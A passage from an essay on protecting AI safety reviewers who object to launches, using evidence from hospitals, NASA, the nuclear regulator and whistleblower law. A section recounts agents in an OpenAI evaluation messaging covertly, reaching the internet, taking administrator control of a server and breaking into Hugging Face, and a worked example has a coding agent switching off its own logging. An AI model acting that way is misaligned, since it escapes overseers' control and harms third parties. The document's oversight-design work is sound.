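The share of people who went along with a bad order ranged from 11% in Rank and Jacobson's study to 95% in Hofling's. The samples were too small for the exact figures to mean much, but such a wide gap suggests that circumstances matter at least as much as character. An AI company controls many of those circumstances. A reviewer who has used the model herself and has a colleague to ask is more like the nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study.

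### Teaching people to object

Hospitals have mostly responded with training, which often teaches the two-challenge rule. According to a workshop report from APSF, an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, aviation developed the rule after accidents in which co-pilots had not successfully challenged their captains. Someone who gets no adequate answer to a concern must raise it again. If that fails too, a co-pilot takes over the controls, and a nurse usually calls someone more senior. Because the rule makes the second challenge a duty, it seems less like a personal attack.

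Trainers also teach a widely used set of increasingly strong phrases called CUS, for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety issue". An AI reviewer might begin with "I'm concerned that the agent switched off its own logging in three test runs." If the sponsor calls this a glitch, she could say, "I'm uncomfortable approving it until somebody has explained those runs." The last step would be, "This is a safety issue, and I object to the launch." If the nurse in Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre had been taught these phrases, she might have done more than announce that the equipment was available.

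In an encouraging early study from 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues reported that anaesthesia trainees in a simulation challenged senior doctors more often and more skilfully after a debriefing that taught them the two-challenge rule. But the study compared the same trainees before and after the debriefing, and they may have improved partly because they now knew what the exercise was about.

Raemer and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016). They studied 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions who were taking a compulsory course in crisis management. A randomly chosen 35 attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then took part in a simulated operation. The other 36 attended the workshop after the simulation. Each person had three occasions to object during the simulation, one each to a surgeon,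 a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no statistically significant difference on any of them.

A trial of this size could miss a modest improvement. It also tested experienced doctors, whose habits may be harder to change than a trainee's. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that trainees taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than trainees given only general teamwork training. Specific training may well help beginners, at least for a while.

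A later trial at two colleges in Alberta suggests that the benefit of practice may not last long. *A multi-institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* followed 52 respiratory therapy students during 2022. All of them had classroom lessons that included the CUS phrases, and a randomly chosen 25 also practised on a computer simulation. About two weeks later, they met the anaesthetist who wouldn't stop trying to insert the breathing tube. Success meant clearly challenging him three times. With the extra practice, 18 of 23 students succeeded, compared with 19 of 27 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

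Months later, 34 of the students returned for a second scenario, in which a doctor broke sterility rules more and more blatantly while inserting a line into an artery. He finally dropped the line in a rubbish bin, took it out and carried on. Only three students used any of the CUS phrases. Many said nothing and, when the researchers asked them afterwards, insisted they hadn't seen him do it, although some had been looking straight at him. They had been busy checking a ventilator. Reviewers can miss things in the same way if each concentrates on her own part of the evidence, so silence that looks like timidity may sometimes result from dividing the work badly.

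The largest difference in the trial was between two colleges, and the researchers hadn't planned it. In the first scenario, 19 of 20 students at one college succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 at the other. When the researchers asked around, they learned that an instructor at the first college had been encouraging students to challenge authority since the start of their course, and nobody at the second had a similar role. This is an anecdote, and the colleges may differ in other ways. But if the instructor's encouragement explains the difference, a senior reviewer who praises juniors for objecting, month after month, would do more good than a workshop.

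Reviews of the literature don't quite agree on how well training people to speak up works. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, combined 11 studies and found that training significantly improved how nurses behaved, but not their attitudes or confidence. It worked best when it was structured, used several teaching methods and lasted long enough. Sur, Besa and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, cite five reviews that failed to show a consistent benefit from communication training. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* (2026) describes the gains in earlier reviews as limited, short-lived and routinely undone by hierarchy. O’Donovan and McAuliffe, in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, report a shortage of research. An AI company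 may as well offer training because it is cheap, but it would be a mistake to rely on it.

Most of this training is also aimed at the person speaking. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* argues that the listener needs it equally, because people tend to listen to reply rather than to understand. In an AI company, that would mean training the sponsors and whoever chairs the review.

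Sur and colleagues describe a case at an American hospital in which a cardiologist prescribed a heart drug to a patient whose heart rhythm made the drug dangerous. The nurses and pharmacy staff knew this and told him so emphatically, but he insisted, and they had no power to stop him. The patient developed a life-threatening arrhythmia. Better phrasing would hardly have helped, because the staff had already objected clearly.

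### Nurses who could stop a procedure

A programme in Michigan gave staff that power over a common procedure, inserting a central venous catheter. This tube ends in or near the heart, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes how 108 intensive care units agreed to five practices, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. Staff worked from a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped any colleague who didn't follow it.

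They had support from senior staff. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, where the approach began, a nurse had to be present at every insertion and had the authority to halt it, according to Today's Hospitalist's *How a simple checklist changed one hospital's approach to bloodstream infections*. In Michigan, each team included a senior manager, such as a hospital executive, according to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*.

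The median infection rate in the 103 units that supplied data fell from 2.7 to zero per 1,000 catheter-days within three months (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). The mean, which a few units with high rates pull upwards, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the end of the 18-month follow-up.

The nurses' new power was only one of several changes the units made, so it's unclear how much it contributed. The units also put the supplies together on one cart, discussed every day whether each catheter could come out, received regular figures on their own infections, and ran a separate programme to improve their safety culture. Before the project, only 13 of the 67 hospitals had included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately. They also could not assign units at random, since every team wanted to take part and choose its own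 starting date, and nearly half the units had no figures from before they began. An earlier study at Johns Hopkins, by Berenholtz (2004), compared the unit with another one, but it also introduced five measures together.

When England tried to copy the programme, more than 200 units took part and brought their infection rate down to 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But units still waiting to join were improving just as fast. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) studied 17 of the participating units and found that 11 had changed little in response. English hospitals had already been under heavy government pressure to reduce infections, and some staff saw the programme as one more order from above. The paper also mentions a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the Michigan programme did improve faster than the general trend. The package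 as a whole therefore probably works in some places, but no study shows how much the power to stop contributes.

The Michigan rule still has a feature worth copying. A nurse could stop a doctor just by pointing out that he hadn't washed his hands, without having to show that the patient would get an infection or that her judgment was better than his. Pointing out a missed step takes little courage, so an AI company could let any reviewer, however junior, halt a review meeting on similarly plain grounds, for example because a required test is missing from the report or the model tested isn't the one due for launch.

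### Why a review meeting differs from an operating theatre

Most of what reviewers disagree about will not fit on a checklist. They may still be disputing months later whether a model would deceive its users if it had more freedom. By contrast, when a patient's oxygen falls to 40%, everyone in the room can see the number, and a wrong decision does visible harm within minutes. The anaesthetists in Raemer's study said uncertainty about the issue was one of the most common reasons they stayed quiet, so AI reviewers, who are uncertain nearly all the time, may speak up even less.

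The slower pace also helps, because a reviewer has time to sleep on her objection, ask a colleague about it and write it down, which the nurses at Elaine Bromiley's operation could not do. Phrases for use in a crisis therefore matter less. When applying the two-challenge rule, if a sponsor promises to look into a concern, the reviewer's second challenge should have a date. Otherwise the project could launch before the sponsor has looked into it.

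Rank may also be a weaker guide to knowledge at an AI company than in a hospital, where the senior doctor usually knows more than the student. A junior evaluator may know more about the model's failures than anyone else at the company because she ran the tests. She may still defer to a famous researcher who has never looked at the logs.

The most serious difference is in the reasons for silence. Anaesthetists in the Boston trial mentioned both respect for experience and fear of repercussions, but nobody in a simulation loses a job or a promotion for what they say to an actor. A reviewer who says nothing because she trusts the sponsor might respond to encouragement. If she is silent because she knows an objection would cost her $280,000, as in the earlier example, a course in assertiveness doesn't reduce that loss, and only the protections for her pay and career can. A well-run meeting helps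 the first reviewer a great deal and the second mainly by making it harder to pretend that she agreed.

### A ninety-minute meeting

Suppose an AI developer has to decide whether all its staff may use a new coding agent. The review body has a chair, two senior reviewers and two junior ones. One junior reviewer has noticed that the agent switched off its own logging in three of 400 test runs.

| Time | Who is present | What happens |
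|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5 p.m. | No meeting | Each reviewer sends a one-page verdict to a minute-taker from internal audit. |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Reviewers and minute-taker | The most junior reviewer gives her verdict first and the chair last. The minute-taker then hands out all five pages. |
| 10:25 | The sponsor and two engineers join them | The chair puts the reviewers' questions. |
| 10:50 | Reviewers and minute-taker | The sponsor and engineers leave. One reviewer, chosen beforehand, argues against the launch. |
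| 11:15 | Reviewers and minute-taker | Everyone writes a final verdict. Anyone who disagrees with the majority dictates her reasons for the minutes. |

No one appears to have tested this procedure as a whole, on AI safety reviewers or anyone else. The evidence for the separate steps is indirect, and stronger for some steps than for others.

Having reviewers write their verdicts before the discussion is the practice with the best evidence. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, but they did this much less often when they could write their answers privately. Written verdicts also deal with the bystander effect, in which each person expects somebody else to mention the problem. The APSF report lists this effect among the reasons for silence in operating theatres.

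When junior reviewers keep quiet, the group can miss many more flaws. Suppose each of the five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If they all report what they notice, the group catches the flaw 83% of the time. If the two juniors keep quiet, it catches the flaw only 66% of the time, so it misses about twice as many flaws. This assumes that the five notice things independently. Reviewers who read the same summary will tend to miss the same things, so each additional reviewer helps less. But if the juniors ran the tests, the group will miss more without their input than the example suggests.

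Having reviewers write their verdicts before they discuss them conflicts with the lesson from Rank and Jacobson, whose nurses could talk to each other. But reviewers who consult before they write may copy whoever is most confident. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers ask anyone about facts, such as whether a log entry is normal, but bar them from discussing verdicts until all five are in.

The case for letting junior people speak first is mostly common sense, since they can't defer to an opinion they haven't heard. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from around the year 200, has the least senior judge speak first in capital cases, though the rule's age doesn't show that it works. Speaking first also puts the least experienced person on the spot, but it should be easier for her if she only has to read out a page she wrote the day before.

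Sending the sponsor out follows the practice of the committees that monitor drug trials. We know from those committees that the step is practical when the stakes are high, but not how many verdicts it changes. The reviewers should keep the sponsor in the room long enough to get real answers, because the objection may rest on a misunderstanding. For example, the engineers may have switched off the logging themselves in those three runs. The chair asks the questions so that the sponsor can't tell who raised which. The rule must also cover the sponsor's allies, because the engineers at Thiokol lost the argument over Challenger after NASA had left the line, while their own managers were still present.

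The evidence for an assigned opponent is mixed. Asch found that a single ally made people far more willing to contradict the group, and an official opponent guarantees a doubter at least one ally. After Elaine Bromiley's death, Harmer similarly suggested that one person in any emergency should keep the record and call out the elapsed time, so that interrupting the consultants would be part of somebody's job. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a devil's advocate, whose role everybody knows is an act, did less for a group's thinking than a person who truly disagreed.

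If one of the five verdicts is an objection, its writer should make the case against launching, if she is willing, and the assigned opponent should help her. If all five favour launching, the opponent has to make the case alone. The minute-taker can choose the opponent by lot, so that no one reviewer becomes known as the difficult one, and can do so a week ahead to leave time for a few extra tests. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs call for a written dissent report, which the opponent could start from if one exists.

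Minutes matter because objections tend to get weakened or lost before they reach senior decision-makers, as happened to the lawyers' advice on Robodebt. The junior reviewer's entry might read: "I object. The agent switched off its logging in three of 400 runs, and nobody has explained why. I would approve if the engineers could reproduce the problem and fix it." The minute-taker reads it back to her, and no one else may edit it.

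Whether to put a junior reviewer's name on her written objection is a harder choice. If it is named, the board can ask her what she meant, but the sponsor can also remember who held up the launch. The company could send the named version to the board committee and an unnamed one to the sponsor. This gives her little protection in a group of five, because the sponsor will often guess correctly who wrote it.

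The minute-taker should also compare each final verdict with the page from Wednesday. People ought to change their minds when they hear something new, and the minutes should record what it was. If the junior reviewer objected on Wednesday and approved on Thursday, "The engineers showed that they had turned the logging off themselves" is a good reason. If no reason is recorded, someone from internal audit should ask her about it privately that week.

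## Giving reviewers a way past the sponsor

Suppose the junior reviewer from the ninety-minute meeting objects to the coding agent and the other four reviewers approve it. The minutes record her objection, but the sponsor has no reason to act on it, and the people who might act may never read the minutes.

Concerns easily get lost on the way up. If a concern has to pass through four people, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time. A second, independent chain of four people would raise this to 65%. If the reviewer can go straight to someone with the power to act, only one person has to listen, and the chance is 80%. These figures are invented, and managers in the same company are hardly independent, but a short route has a large advantage over a long one.

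### Columbia and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. Several of them wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced three separate requests for images, which engineers had made through personal contacts and their own engineering managers instead of the managers running the mission. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard about a request and tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the images. She found nobody, but she had not asked the team analysing the impact. NASA cancelled the request on 22 January, although the Defense Department had already begun to act on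 it.

Those engineers needed photographs to show that the damage was serious, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for photographs. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team, drafted an email calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. Two days later another manager summarised the team's analysis for Ham's group without conveying how uncertain it was, and the group treated the foam as no danger to the flight. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

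Ham, the manager who cancelled the request for photographs, also had a schedule to protect. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board found that schedule pressure affected managers, but this doesn't prove that Ham cancelled the request because of it. Photographs might not have saved the crew, since NASA later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been possible but very risky.

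The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up and then reorganised it within about two years. Today engineering, safety and medical specialists each have a line of authority separate from the programme managers, and they must agree to any decision to accept a remaining safety risk. Many of them still work alongside the programmes they oversee, which helps them understand the work but also exposes them to the programmes' deadlines.

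NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching Discovery in July 2006 because they worried that foam could again break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, heard their arguments and openly overruled them. The two men put their dissent on the record but did not appeal, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, but this time the objections had reached the administrator before he decided.

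### Doctors' suspicions at the Countess of Chester

Doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England did take their concerns to the hospital's top managers, and it took them about a year to get the police involved. Between 2010 and 2014, the hospital's neonatal unit never had more than three deaths in a year, according to Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby*. In 2015 it had eight. Consultants began to suspect that a nurse, Lucy Letby, was deliberately harming babies. Juries later convicted her of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others.

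Letby says she is innocent, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send cases back to the appeal court, is reviewing her convictions. The commission has directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation. Officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence, according to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*.

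The hospital's response can be judged without settling whether she is guilty, because managers had to decide what to do before anyone knew. Lady Justice Thirlwall, who led the public inquiry, did not examine the convictions. According to pslhub, she refused to pause her work during the review and said her report would describe a total failure of safeguarding whatever the review found.

The Lucy Letby inquiry published its report on 15 September 2026 and found "a complete failure" to protect babies on the unit. Nobody seemed to have understood that suspicion of deliberate harm calls for action and "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt" (quoted in Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*).

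The concern stalled at several points. Those at a meeting in May 2016 considered whether Letby might be incompetent or harming babies, and decided to "wait and see". In July the hospital moved her to office work. Its executives then commissioned a series of reviews and did not invite the police to investigate until May 2017.

The two risk registers and the minutes of the directors' meetings also omitted the consultants' concern about deliberate harm, according to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024). The executives' register for July 2016 noted that the clinical lead had highlighted an apparent increase in deaths, but a director who read only that register would not have learned that doctors suspected a colleague of killing the babies.

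The board discussed the deaths several times, and at an extraordinary meeting in July 2016 it accepted the executives' plan. One non-executive director raised concerns about the risk to patients with the nursing director, but the others seem to have agreed with the chair that the police were not needed yet. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, criticises the inquiry for not holding the board responsible. Ham, who has served on several health service boards, points out that a non-executive typically works three or four days a month and relies on executives for information. Getting a concern to the board is therefore not enough if the directors hear about it mainly from the people it criticises.

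In January 2017 the chief executive, Tony Chambers, told the consultants to "draw a line" under the matter and ordered them to apologise to Letby, according to evidence reported in the Jersey Evening Post's *Consultants' concerns over Letby should have led to calling police*. Seven of them sent a letter, and one, Suzy Holt, said she hadn't felt she had a choice.

In their *Written Closing Submission of Senior Management Team 07 March 2025* to the inquiry, the senior managers accept that their relationship with the consultants broke down towards the end of 2016. But they argue, Private Eye reported, that doctors did not enter babies' unexpected collapses in the hospital's incident system, and that doing so might have raised the alarm earlier. This is a fair criticism, since a dated entry is harder to lose than a conversation, but it doesn't explain what the executives did once they knew of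 the suspicion. The police are now investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers.

Two of the Thirlwall Inquiry's 17 recommendations would suit an AI company well. Its *Recommendations* says every hospital trust should have a "clear and predetermined route to senior management" for worrying patterns in data. It also recommends a one-page protocol for suspicions of deliberate harm. Managers would have to act immediately on any concern raised in good faith, even if they didn't believe it and the person raising it was unsure. They could decline to take further action only if the concern was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record that judgment.

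If a hospital acts on suspicion, an innocent nurse may lose her job and her reputation. An AI company can pause a launch for a few days without accusing anyone, so it has less reason to wait for certainty.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI missed several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. According to Not For Private Gain, nobody understood the significance at the time.

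On 27 June, on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required. Responders to the monitoring alert had already found that the evaluation's agents were using an improvised message board. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

After the server crash on 4 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of the server. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not appreciate the message board or its significance while staff repaired the server. Some of the company's responders had known about the board for more than a week.

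The warning on 27 June therefore went only one step, from the engineers who noticed the problem to the on-call staff. No public evidence shows that a sponsor suppressed it or told anyone to keep the evaluation running. The closest thing to pressure was the earlier exchange in which executives told two employees that testing had to keep pace with release dates. That exchange was about monitoring in general, but on-call staff who had absorbed the same message might hesitate to stop a test.

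A simpler explanation is that the responders treated the alert as a familiar security problem. An engineer who sees a port scan will ask whether anyone has broken in, but may not ask why supposedly isolated agents are talking to each other, which is a question for an alignment researcher. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual incident categories, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

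The company has since changed the default. If an automated monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe enough.

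OpenAI is also defining which behaviour its staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who has the authority to pause or restart work, though it was still developing much of this when it published the report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the incident as a sign that safeguards may not be keeping pace with the models. Better monitoring would help, but staff also need to know whom to contact when a monitor finds something unusual.

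### Formal dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has let its staff file "differing professional opinions" since about 1980. An inspector who disagrees with an established position of the agency can use the procedure like this:

1. She discusses the disagreement with her supervisor, who may be able to settle it.
2. If that fails, she submits a written opinion that explains the agency's position, why she thinks it is wrong and what could happen as a result.
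3. A programme manager checks that the opinion qualifies and sends it to the head of the relevant office.
4. That person appoints a panel, usually of three people who haven't worked on the issue. The inspector can suggest people for one of the places.
5. The panel interviews her, examines the evidence and writes a report.
6. The head of the office decides and gives her the reasons in writing. She can appeal to the agency's top manager.

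The NRC has a separate procedure that lets staff refuse to concur with a draft document and have their reasons attached to it. This is closer to what an AI reviewer needs, because it applies before the decision is made.

Michael Peck's case shows that the main procedure can get a reviewer a hearing and a written answer without pausing the activity he objects to. Peck had been the NRC's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2013 he argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel considered his opinion, and the agency rejected it in 2014 and again on appeal. The plant kept running throughout, so the procedure would not have protected anyone in the meantime if Peck had been right.

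In most years, the agency's few thousand employees file only a handful of opinions under the procedure. That could mean that supervisors settle most disputes, or that people are afraid to file. An internal NRC study in 2018 found that some employees who had formally disagreed believed they had suffered reprisals, and that others stayed quiet because they expected the same. These are the employees' own accounts, and a poor appraisal may have other causes. Still, if people fear reprisals at a public agency with no product to launch, an AI company should not assume that a similar procedure will make its reviewers feel safe.

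NASA's formal dissent process is quicker and simpler. An employee can accept a decision, disagree but support it anyway, or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, she and the person she disagrees with write a joint memo setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management in both the programme and the relevant technical authority. She receives the decision in writing, and it becomes part of the project's record. If she isn't satisfied, she can keep appealing, as far as the administrator.

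The joint memo is worth copying because managers receive the objection rather than a colleague's summary, and an agreed list of facts often narrows the dispute. Its weakness is that a junior engineer has to negotiate a document with a senior opponent. There don't seem to be any published figures on how often NASA's staff formally dissent, how often they win, or what happens to them afterwards.

### What the law protects

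A reviewer who goes over a sponsor's head also needs to know whether the company can legally punish her for it. The main laws that might protect her cover different people and different concerns.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself |
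| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | What they reasonably believe is a breach of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws |
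| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

SB 53 probably covers an internal safety reviewer at a large AI company in California, but it may not cover an engineer who comes across a problem by accident, and it doesn't cover a contractor. The law protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, but it doesn't protect going to a journalist.

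The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers risks such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and the harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 doesn't protect a reviewer in an ordinary disagreement, such as when she thinks the chance of some lesser harm is 10% and the sponsor thinks it is 1%, or when she merely thinks that three weeks of testing was too short.

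A reviewer may be in a stronger position if the company has broken its own published rules. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so she can report a skipped step as a breach of the law without proving any danger. But her protection then depends on what her employer chose to publish. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, leaves out several promises from its older Preparedness Framework, as Not For Private Gain points out, including one to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level. A reviewer who complained that the company had broken that promise might have less protection.

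SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. These duties are useful, but monthly updates don't help when a launch is only days away.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but has no whistleblower protection of its own. Staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers more people than SB 53. European law requires an organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the organisation later punishes the person who made the report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

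Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. It would help most in a dispute over a launch, because it covers reports of a failure to respond to a danger even if nobody has broken a law. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, already have federal protection for reporting suspected fraud on shareholders, but an unsafe launch is not usually fraud.

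These laws deal mainly with retaliation after someone reports a concern. None forbids supervisors to interfere with reviewers while they work, as US aviation law does for Boeing's certifiers. A reviewer might win her case years later, when the model would already be in wide use.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting policies

Company policies could cover the disagreements that the law leaves out, but the published ones mostly deal with broken rules. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company might not be complying with the policy. Anthropic promised to investigate, to protect staff who reported from retaliation, and to provide a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to a board member. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a former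 employer, in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

The best feature is that reports about the officer can bypass him, because a report about someone shouldn't have to go through that person. But the officer also helped decide whether to launch. If he had followed every rule but disagreed with a reviewer about the risk, the reviewer would have had no obvious right to an answer from anyone else.

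OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. A few months earlier, it had been criticized for exit agreements under which former employees could lose vested equity for disparaging the company, and had released them from those terms. Under the policy, staff can report suspected breaches of the law or company rules, including through an anonymous hotline, and retaliation is forbidden. The Preparedness Framework lets employees use the same policy to raise concerns about how the company is applying the framework. That wording is broad enough to cover some disagreements, but it sets no deadline and doesn't stop a launch during an investigation.

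A policy also works only if people trust it, and an anonymous hotline does little to reassure them when only two or three people could have known what the caller reported.

### A five-day route

An AI company could write a procedure that lets reviewers take honest disagreements past the sponsor in time to affect the decision. The one proposed here assumes that internal audit is independent of management and that the board has a safety committee. It draws on NASA, the NRC and the Thirlwall Inquiry, but no company has tested it.

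1. Anyone who works on a project or reviews it can file a one-page concern with the duty officer in internal audit, with a copy to the head of the review body. She writes down what she saw, what harm might follow, which decision should wait and what would change her mind. Nobody may edit the page.
2. The duty officer pauses that decision and confirms receipt within two hours. He does not have to agree with the concern. He can refuse a pause only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and he sends the board committee his reasons.
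3. The head of the review body replies in writing by the end of the second working day.
4. If the person who filed the concern isn't satisfied, she can take it to a named executive who sponsors no launches. The executive replies in writing by the end of the fourth day.
5. She can then take it to the chair of the board's safety committee, who speaks to her directly and gives a final decision in writing by the end of the fifth day.

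The reviewer can skip any recipient who sponsors the project or whose conduct she is complaining about. If a recipient misses a deadline, the concern moves up automatically and the pause continues, so nobody can defeat a concern by not replying. Each recipient has a named deputy to cover absences. At OpenAI, the last recipient could be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

The duty officer knows which reviewer filed the concern but can withhold her name from the sponsor. Reporting this way never limits the reviewer's right to contact a regulator, and the company pays for her to consult a lawyer of her choice.

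Suppose the junior reviewer uses this route to raise concerns about the coding agent that switched off its own logging in three of 400 test runs. The other reviewers have outvoted her, and the company plans to give the agent to all its staff on Wednesday.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | She files her page at 9 a.m. By 11 the duty officer has confirmed receipt and paused Wednesday's launch. |
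| Tuesday | The engineers explain that they switched off the logging themselves in two of the runs. They can't explain the third. The head of the review body replies that one run in 400 is acceptable. |
| Wednesday | She appeals, because staff will give the agent about 10,000 tasks a day, and at that rate 25 of them would go unrecorded. The executive orders 2,000 more test runs overnight. |
| Thursday | The agent switched off its logging in five of the 2,000 runs, each time because the disk was nearly full. The executive replies that the launch can go ahead if somebody checks the logs every week. |
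| Friday | She points out that nobody can check logs that don't exist. The committee chair speaks to her and to the sponsor, then decides that staff can have the agent on Monday if the engineers first move the logging to a machine it can't control. |

The launch is three working days late, and the agent turns out to have had a mundane reason for what it did. Nobody has behaved badly, though the head of the review body gave a reasonable-sounding answer based on too little evidence. With one unexplained run in 400, there could have been anywhere from about one unrecorded task a day to nearly 140, so the extra tests were more useful than further argument.

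A pause lasts five days at most, unless a recipient is late, and an employee whose concern is rejected needs new evidence to get a second one, so the route doesn't give every employee the veto that sponsors will worry about. Suppose staff file six concerns a year across 30 projects, and three pauses end on the second day, two on the fourth and one on the fifth. The pauses add up to 19 working days, or less than one day per project, and some won't delay anything because the launch was further off.

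Five days is too long when a system is already running and may be doing harm. In that case the duty officer should have the on-call engineers pause it at once, and the sponsor can then argue for restarting it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is nearly the same for its most severe automated alerts, and a company could extend it to alarms raised by people. Someone who noticed agents passing messages in May would then have had a number to call, and whoever answered would have had to find out what the messages meant before letting the run continue.

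A hospital can manage with fewer steps. A nurse or analyst who distrusts the new triage model could file a one-page objection with the patient safety office, which would return the department to its old procedure while the medical director investigated. Her last appeal would go to the chair of the board's quality committee, who should read the objection before hearing the executives' views on it.

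## Checking whether the protection works

Reviewers can be afraid to object even when a company has excellent rules to protect them. Boeing and OpenAI both forbid retaliation, yet current or former employees of each have described a fear of speaking up. To find out whether the rules protect reviewers in practice, somebody has to look at what happened when reviewers disagreed with a sponsor, and whether they kept quiet when they should have disagreed.

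### Reviewers who never object

If a review body has approved every project so far, the sponsors may have captured the reviewers, or the projects may all have been safe. If 10% of projects deserve a block and good reviewers catch all of them, the chance of seeing no blocks is 35% after ten reviews and 0.2% after sixty. A company with thirty projects a year would therefore need about two years of unbroken approvals before it had strong evidence against the reviewers.

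That answer depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of projects deserve a block, and nobody knows the true share. If it is only 2%, honest reviewers would approve sixty projects in a row 30% of the time. The table shows how a board might revise its opinion if it began by thinking there was a 20% chance that its reviewers were captured and would never object to anything.

| Reviews without an objection | Chance of capture, if 10% of projects deserve a block | Chance of capture, if 2% do |
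|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 42% | 23% |
| 30 | 86% | 31% |
| 60 | 99% | 46% |

Real reviewers also raise false alarms, which makes a record with no objections more suspicious. In the threshold model, a reviewer with a threshold of 1 would object to about 23% of projects if 10% were unsafe, and would approve ten in a row only about 8% of the time.

The calculation leaves out an innocent explanation, which is that reviewers who work closely with the engineers may get flaws fixed before the formal verdict, so that nothing remains to block. If so, there should be a record of the fixes. The board should ask how often reviewers attached conditions or requested changes, as well as how often they said no. A review body that has done none of these things in sixty reviews should explain why.

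### Six things to measure

Internal audit could give the board six measures each year. All of them can mislead.

| Measure | Worrying result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Objections and overrides | Executives override most objections | The reviewers are too cautious |
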